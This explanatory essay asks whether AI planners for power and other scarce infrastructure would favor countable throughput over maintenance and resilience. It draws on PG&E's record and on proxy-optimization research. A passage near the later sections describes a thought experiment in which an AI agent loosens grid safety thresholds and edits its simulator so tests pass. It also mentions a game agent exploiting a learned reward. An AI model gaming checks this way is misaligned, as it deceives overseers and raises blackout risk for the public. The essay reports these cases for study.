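# Would AI Planners for Scarce Infrastructure Favor Measurable Throughput over Resilience and Maintenance?

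## The question and the terms it needs

An electric utility that lacks the crew hours to both connect new customers and service its old equipment has to postpone some of that work. Planners of power, water, transport and repair work routinely face such choices, and software already makes or drafts some of them. New connections are easier to count than maintenance because each one has a date and a customer, while servicing a circuit breaker, if it works, prevents a failure that nobody then sees. The question is whether AI systems in charge of such choices would systematically favor the work that is easier to count and neglect upkeep, spare capacity and fairness.

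Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for much of northern and central California, has struggled with this choice for years. In 2023, new homes in its territory stood empty for months waiting for power. Legal Planet's *Connecting New Housing to Needed Energy Service* (2023) reports that the company said wildfire work left it no staff time for new connections. Hieta (2025), of California's Public Advocates Office, recounts that PG&E told state legislators it had slowed connections to do wildfire and maintenance work, a decision it now considers a mistake. The legislature then passed a law requiring the state regulator to set connection deadlines. PG&E put a special team on the backlog and finished more than 13,000 connection jobs in 2024, 30 percent more than the year before, according to a report for the governor's emergency office, Cal OES's *Report to California Legislature Regarding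 Filsinger Energy Partners* (2025).

Meanwhile, PG&E's substations were aging. The *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (Filsinger Energy Partners, 2026) describes an internal company review that found wildfire, capacity and interconnection spending had taken priority over replacing substation equipment before it failed. In 2023 and 2024, PG&E spent $356.9 million on emergency replacements, about twice the planned $175.5 million. It spent only about $43,000 of an authorized $6.9 million on replacing substation batteries before they failed. These batteries keep the protective switches working when a substation loses its own supply. People, not AI, made these decisions. Wildfire work, much of which is itself maintenance, took priority in both episodes, so the choice was not simply between connections and maintenance.

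A *planner* is whoever or whatever divides limited resources among uses. The *principal* is the person or body the planner acts for. For PG&E, that could mean the shareholders, the customers or the state, who don't all want the same thing. The *objective* is the quantity the planner tries to maximize, such as the number of customers connected this quarter. That number measures *throughput*, the amount delivered per unit of time, as do megawatts connected, tons moved or calls answered. PG&E (2025) reported its progress this way, with 13,640 new connections in 2024 and a monthly record of 1,700 in October.

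A *constraint* is a limit that a plan may not break, such as the crew hours available. It is *binding* when relaxing it would allow a better score. It's easy to misjudge which constraint is binding. *Electrical Distribution Planning*, the California Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's background paper for a May 2023 hearing, traced much of the frustration in PG&E's territory to shortages of equipment such as transformers. Adding crew hours does not help a job that is waiting for a transformer.

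A *floor* is a constraint that sets a minimum, for example on hours of *preventive maintenance*, which is work done before a failure to make it less likely. PG&E has something close to a floor, which it calls a guardrail. This is the number of replacements per year that would keep its equipment from falling further behind. The guardrail for circuit breakers in distribution substations is 80 a year, but Filsinger's figures show that the company forecast 19 for 2025 and 42 for 2026. If the budget can override the guardrail, it is a target rather than a constraint, and optimizing software would treat the two very differently.

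Connections per quarter is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants (presumably something like dependable service for everybody at an affordable price). The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives more familiar examples, such as test scores for education and step counts for health, and grants that proxies are useful when the real goal is too complicated to measure. *Proxy failure* occurs when raising the proxy further makes the real outcome worse.

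California's connection deadlines show how a proxy can leave things out. The accounting firm EY, which PG&E hired to assess its performance under the new law, noted in its *SB 410 Powering Up Californians Act Assessment* (2025) that the reported average times cover only completed jobs, and that PG&E had completed about 48 percent of the applications it received between January 2023 and June 2025. For single-customer service lines, 98.1 percent of the completed jobs met the time limit. A planner scored on that percentage could raise it by finishing the easy jobs and leaving the hard ones in the queue, though this doesn't mean anyone at PG&E did so.

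*Slack* is capacity, stock or time that is unused in normal conditions, such as a crew with no job on Tuesday or a spare transformer in the yard. *Utilization* is the share of capacity in use, so slack lowers it and looks like waste to anyone who tracks it. In the talk *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, Alderson (2024), a professor of operations research at the US Naval Postgraduate School, complains that "optimized" has come to mean "efficient", with no waste and no slack, and that systems optimized this way are brittle. According to PG&E's internal review, the utility had so little slack in spare equipment that some substations were running on temporary materials two years or more after the first failure.

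*Reliability* is continued service under ordinary, expected faults, and utilities have standard numbers for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Reliability and Power System Resilience* includes one of them, the average number of interruptions per customer per year. *Resilience* is the ability to limit the loss of service in a severe or unexpected disruption and to recover from it. Daily Energy Insider's *Experts say electric system resiliency efforts should focus on customer impact* quotes the US energy regulator's similar definition, which begins with the ability to "withstand and reduce the magnitude and/or duration of disruptive events".

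Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), however, argue that recovery doesn't belong in the definition. Grid Strategies (2018), a consultancy, points out that many reliability measures also improve resilience, and that the same companies and regulators have long handled both under one name.

Still, resilience is harder to measure than reliability. The Congressional Research Service, citing the US Department of Energy, reports that grid resilience has no commonly used metric. It also notes that some jurisdictions leave storm outages out of their reliability figures. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that PG&E's average outage time, excluding major event days, fell from 276 minutes per customer in 2024 to 224 in 2025, partly because of milder weather. The improvement is real, but the principal can learn very little from it about what would happen if a sixty-year-old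 transformer caught fire in a heat wave. Alderson makes the general point that reliability is a population statistic, which summarizes the past behavior of many similar units and is a weak guide once conditions change.

A *hard-to-quantify value* has no agreed measure or price. The standard example is fairness between districts. If crews can reach only one of two neighborhoods this week, somebody has to decide how much it matters that the neighborhood left waiting also waited last time. Resilience is hard to measure too, but engineers at least agree that it concerns hours of lost service.

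### Three kinds of AI planner

"AI planner" can mean three quite different things, and each comes by its objective in a different way.

A solver is a program that searches for the plan that scores best under a written formula. *SolverLLM* (2025) defines the task in the usual way, as finding the best decision by a numeric objective while satisfying a set of constraints. Anyone can read the objective. A value that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints has no influence on the plan.

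A policy trained by reward is a rule for acting, usually a neural network, that training adjusts by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers write the reward but not the policy. The policy's behavior also depends on the discount factor, a number below one that multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so later rewards count for less.

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares a solver-type search program with trained policies on the same task. Six machine bearings wear out, and a single crew can service one per time step. Each service costs 25, and the experiments varied the penalty for a failure from 100 to 10,000. The search program ruled out failures, so its schedules had none at any penalty. The trained policies weighed failures against other costs, and some failures persisted even when the penalty was high. Lee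 and colleagues describe a "structural bias toward zero-maintenance" when equipment lasts beyond the period in which discounted penalties still carry much weight. The bearings lasted between 515 and 2,803 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 (an illustrative figure, not theirs), a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than one percent of its size, so a policy that skips early maintenance gets almost no sign that anything is wrong.

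The cost formula may also have contributed. It assigns a cost of 1 per step to a running bearing and none to a failed one, and it gives no credit for the work bearings do. Without discounting, a bearing that fails at step 515 and stays out of service until the run ends at step 8,000 saves nearly 7,500 in running costs, which is more than a failure penalty of 5,000. So some of the neglect could be a correct response to an odd reward.

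A language model gets its objective from instructions in ordinary words. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, distinguish models that work out a plan themselves from models that translate the request into a formula and pass it to a solver. Both kinds start from a written request, which can leave out information they need. *SAILOR* (2026) describes a typical user who doesn't know which numbers the problem requires and omits or only implies costs, capacities or penalties. In the task studied in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), the text lists resources, requirements and preferences but no objective, so the model has to determine what to optimize.

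Models do fill these gaps. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o-series models made up reasonable values for costs that a problem had left out. It also describes a problem in IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial planning tasks, that called for "minimizing costs and maximizing coverage area", two objectives that conflict. Solving such a problem requires weighting the objectives, and if the user doesn't set the weights, the model will.

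Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints as the commonest error in such translations, especially where the constraint is domain knowledge that the user took for granted. This matters because dropping a constraint is a one-sided mistake. It can only widen the range of permitted plans, so the best available score goes up or stays the same, and never goes down. If the lost constraint was a floor on maintenance hours, the error favors throughput every time. (If it was a limit on how many customers to connect, the error also favors throughput. A lost limit on overtime might favor both kinds of work.)

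Checking the model's formula against its code doesn't fully solve this, because both can omit the same requirement, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *ORSMT*. Their tool for checking the two against each other raised the share of outputs in which formula and code matched from 43.2 to 88.2 percent over 3,034 problems. The share that both matched and gave the correct answer reached only 40.2 percent.

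### What would count as a bias

A planner can choose connections over maintenance without being biased. It has done its job if the principal would make the same choice knowing the odds of failure, the consequences of an outage and how the wait affects the families without power.

Let *m* be the share of crew hours that a planner gives to upkeep in some task, and *m*\* the share that the fully informed principal would give. The shortfall is *d* = *m*\* − *m*. Every planner makes mistakes, so *d* will be positive in some tasks and negative in others. A planner has a systematic bias toward throughput if the average of *d* stays positive as more tasks of different kinds are added. The same test works for spare capacity, but it works for fairness only to the extent that one can say what the principal would want.

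The PG&E story proves little by this test. It concerns one company, and the mistake PG&E admitted, making too few connections, is an error in the other direction. The admission is also weak evidence of what a fully informed principal would have chosen, because PG&E made it before legislators whose constituents were waiting for power. The bearing experiment shows departures in both directions too, if its cost formula is taken as the principal's wish. When the formula put a low penalty on failures, the search program, which was banned from allowing any, spent more than the formula justified, and the trained policies ran at lower cost. AI planners as a class may have no common lean. In practice, *m*\* is rarely available, because nobody has written down the true objective for a city as an experimenter can for a toy problem.

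Three separate claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that AI planners neglect upkeep, resilience and hard-to-quantify values, meaning that *d* is positive for them. The second is that they neglect these things more than human planners do. Testing this requires people and AI systems to work on the same tasks, and the result could be that both have a positive *d* but the AI's is smaller. The third is that scarcity makes the neglect worse, meaning that *d* grows as crew hours shrink. A fall in *m* alone wouldn't show this, because the principal might also want less upkeep in an emergency, in which case *m*\* falls too.

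The claim about scarcity has at least a plausible mechanism. Peran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a language model could reach the best possible score while capturing only half of the true constraints, because the missing ones did not affect the optimum. Similarly, a utility with plenty of crew hours might not notice that its planner had dropped the maintenance floor until hours ran short and the floor would have been binding.

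People who expect AI planners to favor throughput and people who doubt it disagree mostly about what would cause such a bias. One view is that optimization itself would cause it, because a planner that pushes hard on a measurable objective takes resources from whatever the objective omits. Since no one can write down everything that matters, a stronger optimizer makes the neglect worse. A second view is that the cause would be a fixable mistake in the specification, such as leaving out a penalty for failure or a minimum level of maintenance. Once the formula or the instructions include these, the same optimizing power protects resilience and maintenance. A third view is that the cause lies in institutions, because regulators, owners and budget offices decide what counts before any planner starts work. An AI planner would then continue whatever neglect or care was already present in the goals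 they set.

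## The case that optimizers neglect what they are not told to value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the view that optimization itself would cause the neglect. In its model, a principal cares about *L* attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a machine. For a power company, the attributes might be the number of homes with power, the condition of the substations, the stock of spare transformers and the fairness of the waiting list. The principal's true utility rises with each attribute. The machine maximizes a proxy utility, which depends on fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each of those.

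Resources are limited, so a state of the world is feasible only if its cost, which rises with every attribute, stays within a budget. Each attribute also has a lower bound, such as zero spare transformers. The machine changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. For the proof, suppose the final state still had maintenance above the minimum. Cutting it slightly would lower the cost without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on maintenance. Spending the savings on a few more connections would then raise the proxy while keeping the state feasible, so the supposed final state did not have the highest possible proxy.

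This argument does not depend on how much the principal cares about maintenance, or on anything specific to throughput. By the same proof, an optimizer whose proxy counted only maintenance hours would drive connections to their minimum. A bias toward throughput follows only if we also assume that designers mostly leave out things like upkeep and resilience. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example of how that might happen. A website that recommends content can easily measure advertising revenue, can measure the quality of engagement and the diversity of content at some expense, and can hardly measure the well-being of its community. Their imagined designers use revenue and engagement. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls, and every other pair of attributes also ends in a loss. For infrastructure, the added assumption is plausible for resilience and fairness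 but weaker for maintenance, since hours worked and breakers replaced are easy to count.

Theorem 1 doesn't prove any harm. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark, the result "may not even be suboptimal", because the principal might be best off with the missing attribute at its minimum. Their Theorem 2 gives the condition for guaranteed harm, which they call compactness. For any level of utility, the set of all states that reach it within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed and of finite extent. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must put it either over budget or below the chosen level of utility. Diminishing returns tend to make this true, since each further connection adds less utility for the resources it takes.

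If compactness holds, optimizing a proxy that omits some attributes can push utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

Neth objects that the result depends mostly on the features having low lower bounds. In his example, true utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to *y* = 0 and *x* ≈ 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25. This is a loss if the starting point was (3, 3), where true utility was 6, but a gain if it was (2, 2), where true utility was 4. Compactness holds in both cases. The lower bound at zero limits the damage, and if *y* could fall to −10, the same proxy would bring true utility down to about −5.7. In infrastructure, the bound depends on what one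 counts. Maintenance hours can't fall below zero, but the equipment can keep deteriorating for years after they reach it, until it is destroyed.

The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can't go below some number, then every feasible state has at least that much utility, however extreme the state is, so the set of states that meet that threshold is unbounded. Yet a proxy can still fail when utility has a lower bound. Neth shows this by passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The ranking of states stays the same and optimizing the proxy leads to the same wrong corner, but compactness no longer holds.

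He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing feature is above its minimum. Given Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires that some missing feature is above its minimum at the starting point, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3) but not the one at (2, 2).

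Actual Balance is easy to believe for a working power grid. Few people would trade the present grid for one that nobody services, no matter how many new connections it added. It is less obvious for a badly run system, which has less to lose and so could gain from optimizing even a crude proxy.

Both conditions depend only on how states rank, so they don't show how large the loss is. Neth measures the loss separately, as the gap between the best feasible outcome and the one the proxy leads to. In his original example, the gap is about 2.4 out of a possible 6.6. On the S-shaped curve, the gap at the same wrong corner is only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether an omission matters in practice depends heavily on the size of this gap.

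### A crew with too few hours

A small example shows how the loss can depend on scarcity. Suppose a utility divides crew hours between connections and maintenance, and the true value of a plan is √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the hours spent on connections and *y* the hours spent on maintenance, so the first hours of either kind of work are worth the most. The planner's proxy counts only connections, and enough customers are waiting to fill 60 hours of connection work.

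With 100 hours, the best plan puts 50 into connections and 50 into maintenance, and is worth 14.14. The planner puts 60 hours into connections. If the crew spends the remaining 40 on maintenance, the plan is worth 14.07, a loss of about 0.5 percent. With only 60 hours, the best plan is 30 and 30, worth 10.95. The planner, using the same proxy, puts all 60 into connections, and the plan is worth 7.75, a loss of about 29 percent.

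| Crew hours available | Best plan (connections / maintenance) | Proxy planner's plan | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 40 / 40 | 60 / 20 | 3.4% |
| 70 | 35 / 35 | 60 / 10 | 7.8% |
| 60 | 30 / 30 | 60 / 0 | 29% |
| 40 | 20 / 20 | 40 / 0 | 29% |

Most of the damage occurs as the hours fall from 70 to 60 and the last maintenance disappears. The maintenance shortfall (*d* in the test for bias) grows from 0.1 at 100 hours to 0.5 at 60.

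The example depends on some choices, though, including what happens to the leftover hours. The objective doesn't determine this, because the proxy is equally high whether the crew services breakers or sits in the depot. If the 40 hours go unused, the loss at 100 hours is 45 percent rather than 0.5. A planner whose formula included even a small labor cost would leave the 40 hours unused.

The result also depends on the limit of 60 hours. If the waiting list were endless, the planner would never schedule maintenance, and the loss would be 29 percent at any number of hours. Scarcity makes the omission worse only where the crew can finish the measured work when hours are plentiful. Once maintenance is at zero, further cuts in hours don't raise the percentage.

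Finally, the square roots are only an assumption. If true value were *x* + *y*, an hour of either kind of work would always be equally useful, and the omission would do no harm as long as the crew stayed busy. If value were the product *xy*, both kinds of work would be indispensable, and a plan with no maintenance would be worth nothing. Real maintenance probably falls somewhere between these cases, and it varies from one piece of equipment to the next.

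### Paying for the measured task

Economists studied the same problem in people decades ago. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider workers who produce goods and also look after the machines they use. Paying them by the piece can lead them to neglect or abuse the machines.

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between two equally tiring tasks. The employer can measure only one, but the job is worthless if the other gets no attention. The worker will put in some effort without extra pay. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance.

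Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero in a model where a worker divides attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. With any bonus, however small, the worker earns most by giving all attention to the measured task, and the employer gets nothing of value. With a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will go along with what the employer prefers. Even a tiny bonus has this effect because the model assumes that attention moves freely between the tasks. If the tasks wear people out in different ways, a small bonus may be fine.

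In a second result, the unmeasured task is maintaining an asset whose value is hard for accountants to assess. If the employer owns the asset and needs both output and maintenance, a fixed wage is again best. A contractor who owns the asset can be given strong rewards for output, because the contractor also bears the cost of neglecting the asset. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast food as a real example. Chains like McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

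This evidence counts somewhat against expecting neglect everywhere, because it suggests that human organizations often anticipate the problem and respond by rewarding output only weakly. They can also restrict what workers do, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The utility could separate the tasks by keeping a maintenance crew whose hours the connection planner can't reassign.

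*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI. The comparison works well for the distortion but less well for the fixed wage. A salaried worker with no bonus still does the job, partly out of goodwill, but a solver with no weight on output has no objective left, so any feasible plan is as good as any other. A language model told in ordinary words to run the crews sensibly might be closer to the salaried worker, but only experiments can show whether it is.

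### When the objective mentions everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective can fail even when it lists every attribute the principal cares about. The paper studies "tradeoff proxies", which rise with each of these attributes but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate.

A tradeoff proxy, which rises with every attribute, leads to an efficient state, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. But there are usually many efficient states, and Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible states are bounded, each efficient state maximizes some tradeoff proxy. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy can therefore lead to the worst efficient state. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise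 with both still lead to the most meals possible and no satisfaction at all.

The crew example can fail in the same way. Suppose the planner now counts maintenance and maximizes 1.01*x* + *y*, so that an hour of connections is worth one percent more than an hour of maintenance. With 60 hours available and enough customers waiting, the planner gives all 60 to connections, and the loss is the same 29 percent as when the formula left out maintenance. The weights are nearly right, since at the best plan an extra hour of either kind is worth the same. But the formula has no diminishing returns, so every hour goes to the activity with the slightly higher weight. Linear programming, a standard planning method, uses objectives of this form, which is one reason that planners who use it rely so much on constraints.

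If the weight were 0.99 instead of 1.01, though, all the hours would go to maintenance. Errors in the weights can do great harm without consistently favoring either throughput or maintenance. They would favor throughput overall only if designers undervalued maintenance more often than they overvalued it. Designers may well do so, but the bias would then come from them and their data rather than from optimization.

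Cross and colleagues also give an example with railroad switches. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent can send each of them straight on or make it turn. If both turn, they crash. The agent's values match the human ones in three of the four possible settings, but it rates the crash as the best outcome. More generally, they prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, one wrong value can be enough for catastrophe. As they acknowledge, the theorem is only about which proxies exist and gives no probability that training would produce one. It would be odd for training to produce an agent that disagrees with people only about train crashes, whereas a scheduler with a linear formula and slightly wrong weights would be quite ordinary.

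### Throughput as a means

People rarely want throughput for its own sake. A utility closes repair jobs so that customers have power, and it would prefer to have fewer of them to close. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a reward function gives some credit for a step toward a goal as well as for the goal itself.

Their example has three states. In the common state, nothing happens and the reward is 0. From there the agent can try to move to an intermediate state, at a penalty of 1, and from the intermediate state it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward *M*. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move again. However, it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

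Suppose, for illustration, that *M* is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a hundred per step. An agent that always moves on completes a cycle in about 102 steps and receives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy adds 5 points for each step in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the goal's reward. An agent that stays there collects 5 proxy points per step, compared with about 1.03 for one that keeps moving on to the goal. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

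They expect the problem when the really valuable states are hard to revisit and an agent can easily repeat steps that are useful but unrewarding. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there because the function rewarded being close to the key.

Not every measure of throughput fits this pattern. A new connection gives a household electricity, which is a large part of what the principal wants, and a planner can't connect the same house over and over. Repairs completed and calls answered fit much better. A transformer that a crew patches ten times produces ten completed repairs, while one that it replaces produces a single job and then years of nothing. Preventive maintenance lowers the count by removing the failures that crews would otherwise repair. A planner scored on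 repairs would then have a positive incentive to avoid upkeep, which is worse than having no incentive to do it. (Maintenance hours are also a means. A planner told to maximize those could send crews to service equipment that was in perfect order.)

This kind of error can arise even if no one writes it into a formula. A common way to train a reward function is to show people pairs of short episodes and ask which they prefer. People tend to consider what they expect to happen afterward. A dispatcher may choose the week with more completed repairs because she expects fewer outages next month. The usual method treats her choice as a judgment of that week alone, so the learned function can reward completed repairs for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, with unlimited data on single steps, the learned reward equals the expected future value plus a constant.

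### The long run and uncertainty

One objection to Theorem 1 is that it describes only the long-run outcome. Neth grants that the model does not show how quickly a proxy goes wrong.

The theorem's long run, however, is measured in optimization steps rather than years. A solver may maximize its formula in a minute, and the first plan it produces can already include no maintenance. The objection is stronger for trained policies, which usually stop well short of the maximum, and for human managers, who adjust last year's plan a little at a time.

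Partially optimizing a proxy can improve a plan. Suppose the crew with 60 hours starts with 10 hours of connections and 50 of maintenance, a plan worth 10.23. As the planner shifts hours toward connections, true value rises to 10.95 after 20 hours have shifted, when the split is even, and falls back to 10.23 after 40. Shifting the last 10 hours lowers it to 7.75.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly weak conditions, there is some proxy that, when optimized to a limited degree, beats the starting point on average, even if it contains very little information about what the principal wants.

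In the crew example, we know to stop optimizing at 30 hours because the true value is written out in full. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that in realistic cases nobody can find the stopping point in advance. They draw on recent probabilistic work about the gap between the proxy and the true goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap, optimizing the proxy remains useful. If extreme gaps are more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Telling which case applies would require the true goal in mathematical form, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

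Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a system with many abilities has many ways to drift from what people want. The underlying theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, and a program that assigns crews to jobs has far fewer ways to go wrong. A utility company can also watch for trouble and revise the objective. But as Neth points out, the effects of a proxy on true utility may come late, and other causes may hide them. For example, equipment may run for years after maintenance is skipped, and when it fails, it's often after a storm, which makes the role of the missed maintenance harder to see.

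Another objection is that the basic model contains no uncertainty, whereas maintenance and spare capacity exist to deal with events that may never happen. Neth answers part of this by letting each feature stand for an expected value, such as the expected number of transformers in working order. Theorem 1 and his balance conditions then hold as before. But he notes that this version ignores how the features vary together, which people may care about and which is a serious omission for resilience. Ten substations that each fail once in a random year and ten that all fail in the same heat wave have the same expected number of failures, but only the heat wave leaves a city without power. A planner that considers only the expected number would rate the two cases the same, so the model, if anything, understates the neglect of resilience.

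Marklund and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, assume that the designer sets the objective without knowing how the world works, and that the agent finds out before it acts. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. This is a thought experiment, but it shows how optimizing a standard measure of reliability could reduce resilience, even when the objective doesn't include throughput.

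Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the minimum information about the principal's wishes that an objective must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it safely. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent can bring about. They treat an outcome as a complete record of everything that happens afterward, which could take terabytes to write down, and suggest that a safe objective might need millions or billions of times that much information.

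The figure is very different under milder assumptions: a safety threshold of 0.5, a score of around 0.01 for maximizing an unrelated objective (strictly, the mean score plus half a standard deviation), and at most a one-in-a-million chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. The formula then gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. A utility could easily supply that much information, though it might not be enough. Nobody has estimated the real values for a planner that only assigns crews.

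The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one blackout is would reveal nothing about a similar blackout a mile away. A second version relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members share the same value, though the groups are still independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little if similar outcomes are possible under the same circumstances. A planner that could infer from one burned-out substation that people dislike burned-out substations in general would need much less instruction than the first version implies.

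## The case that a better-specified optimizer protects resilience

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like deliveries, repairs and power supply, respond to the theorems on omitted attributes by arguing that the formula should include those attributes. An optimizer maximizes the formula it is given, so whether its plan includes a spare transformer depends on whether the formula makes one worth having.

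Researchers can express resilience mathematically in many ways. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026), a review of work on linked energy networks, identifies two common objectives: keeping service during a disruption as close to normal as possible, and minimizing total cost. A planner can combine these objectives using weights, or it can compute a Pareto frontier, the set of plans where neither objective can improve without making the other worse, and let a person choose among them.

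### Two towns and three lines

Suppose one power plant supplies two towns, Easton and Weston, and each needs 40 megawatts (MW). A separate line from the plant to each town can carry 60 MW, and a line between the towns can carry 10 MW. On a normal day, the plant delivers all 80 MW.

The standard safety rule for power grids, N-1, requires a grid with N components to keep working after losing any one of them. To apply the rule, a planner removes one component from a model of the grid and calculates how power would flow through the rest. The planner checks that every customer still has power and that no line carries more than its limit, then puts the component back and removes the next one.

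The two towns fail this test. If the Easton line goes down, the Weston line has 20 MW to spare, but the line between the towns can carry only 10, so the towns receive 50 MW instead of 80. To pass, each main line would need a capacity of 80 MW and the line between the towns 40. Both main lines would then run at half capacity on a normal day. A solver whose only objective is to minimize cost would still include this slack, because the rule excludes the cheaper plans.

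*A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion* (Forghani, Reichenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that N-1 is a standard requirement of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Planners like it because it is simple to compute. A grid with 20 lines has only 20 single losses to check, but 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. The rule is also pass or fail, so a utility that can't afford to pass gets no guidance on what to do first.

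Suppose the two-town utility can afford one project. It can connect 20 MW of new customers in Easton, raise the capacity of the line between the towns to 20 MW, or protect Easton's main line so that it never fails. The table shows the power delivered in each case. For the averages, each unprotected main line is out of service one percent of the time, independently of the other, and the line between the towns always works.

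| Project | Normal day (MW) | Worst single loss (MW) | Worst two losses (MW) | Average (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 0 | 79.4 |
| Connect new customers | 100 | 50 | 0 | 99.1 |
| Widen the line between towns | 80 | 60 | 0 | 79.6 |
| Protect the Easton line | 80 | 50 | 40 | 79.7 |

Stochastic optimization gives each scenario a probability and chooses the plan with the best average result, allowing for how operators would respond once they knew what had failed. If the objective is average delivery, serving the new customers is easily the best project. Outages barely affect that result, even though the formula includes them with the correct probabilities. They start to matter if the planner also subtracts a penalty for power that customers needed and didn't get. Once the penalty for each missing megawatt exceeds about 32 times the credit for a delivered one, protecting the Easton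 line becomes the best project.

Robust optimization ignores probabilities and chooses the plan that does best in the worst scenario on a list. If the list contains each loss on its own, the utility should widen the line between the towns. If it also contains every pair of losses, the utility should protect the Easton line. Spending on the new customers is never the best choice. Forghani and colleagues repeat the usual complaint that robust optimization can be too conservative and lead planners to spend money on combinations of failures that might never happen.

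### Planning against an attacker

The columns for the worst losses are a small case of the defender-attacker-defender model, which Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, explain how to build. A defender first chooses projects within a budget. An attacker then removes the components whose loss does the most damage, up to some limit. Finally, the operator of the system sees the damage and makes the best of what remains. For a system that delivers something, the whole problem is

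max over *w*, min over *x*, max over *y* of *f*(*w*, *x*, *y*),

where *w* stands for the projects, *x* for the losses, *y* for the flows after the damage and *f* for the amount delivered. The attacker need not be a real enemy. It is a way to search for the worst storm or coincidence.

The function *f* in this formula is throughput. Alderson and colleagues advise modelers to start with the operator's ordinary problem, such as moving as much cargo as possible, and then add the attacker and the defender around it. So a planner can sometimes protect resilience without a new measure, by maximizing the throughput that would remain after the damage instead of the throughput on a normal day.

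A planner can solve a small problem by trying every combination of defense and attack. Alderson and colleagues give the example of the seven bridges in the San Francisco Bay Area. There are 35 ways to protect three of them and 21 ways to attack two, so the planner needs to run a traffic model only 735 times. For larger systems, they use a method that starts with one attack and finds the best defense against it. The method then finds the worst attack on that defense and looks for the defense that does best against all the attacks found so far. Each round narrows the range in which the best possible result must lie, and the search stops when the range is small enough.

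Alderson and colleagues' main example is the Soviet rail network of about 1955, which could carry 163,000 tons a day between two chosen points. Losing the worst four sections of track would cut this to about 50,000 tons, and losing the worst seven would cut it to zero. If the defender protects the six sections most worth protecting, the network can still carry just over 80,000 tons after the worst four losses. They also tried 10,000 random attacks of each size, and even the most damaging of these did far less damage than the worst attack. A planner that tests its plans only against random accidents could therefore easily miss the most damaging combination of losses.

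In one study of a real power system, the worst attack of a given size hit three substations. If the utility protected one of them, the worst attack instead hit four substations outside the original three. So a utility can't just rank its equipment by importance and work down the list. An optimizer is useful because people are bad at seeing which combinations of equipment matter.

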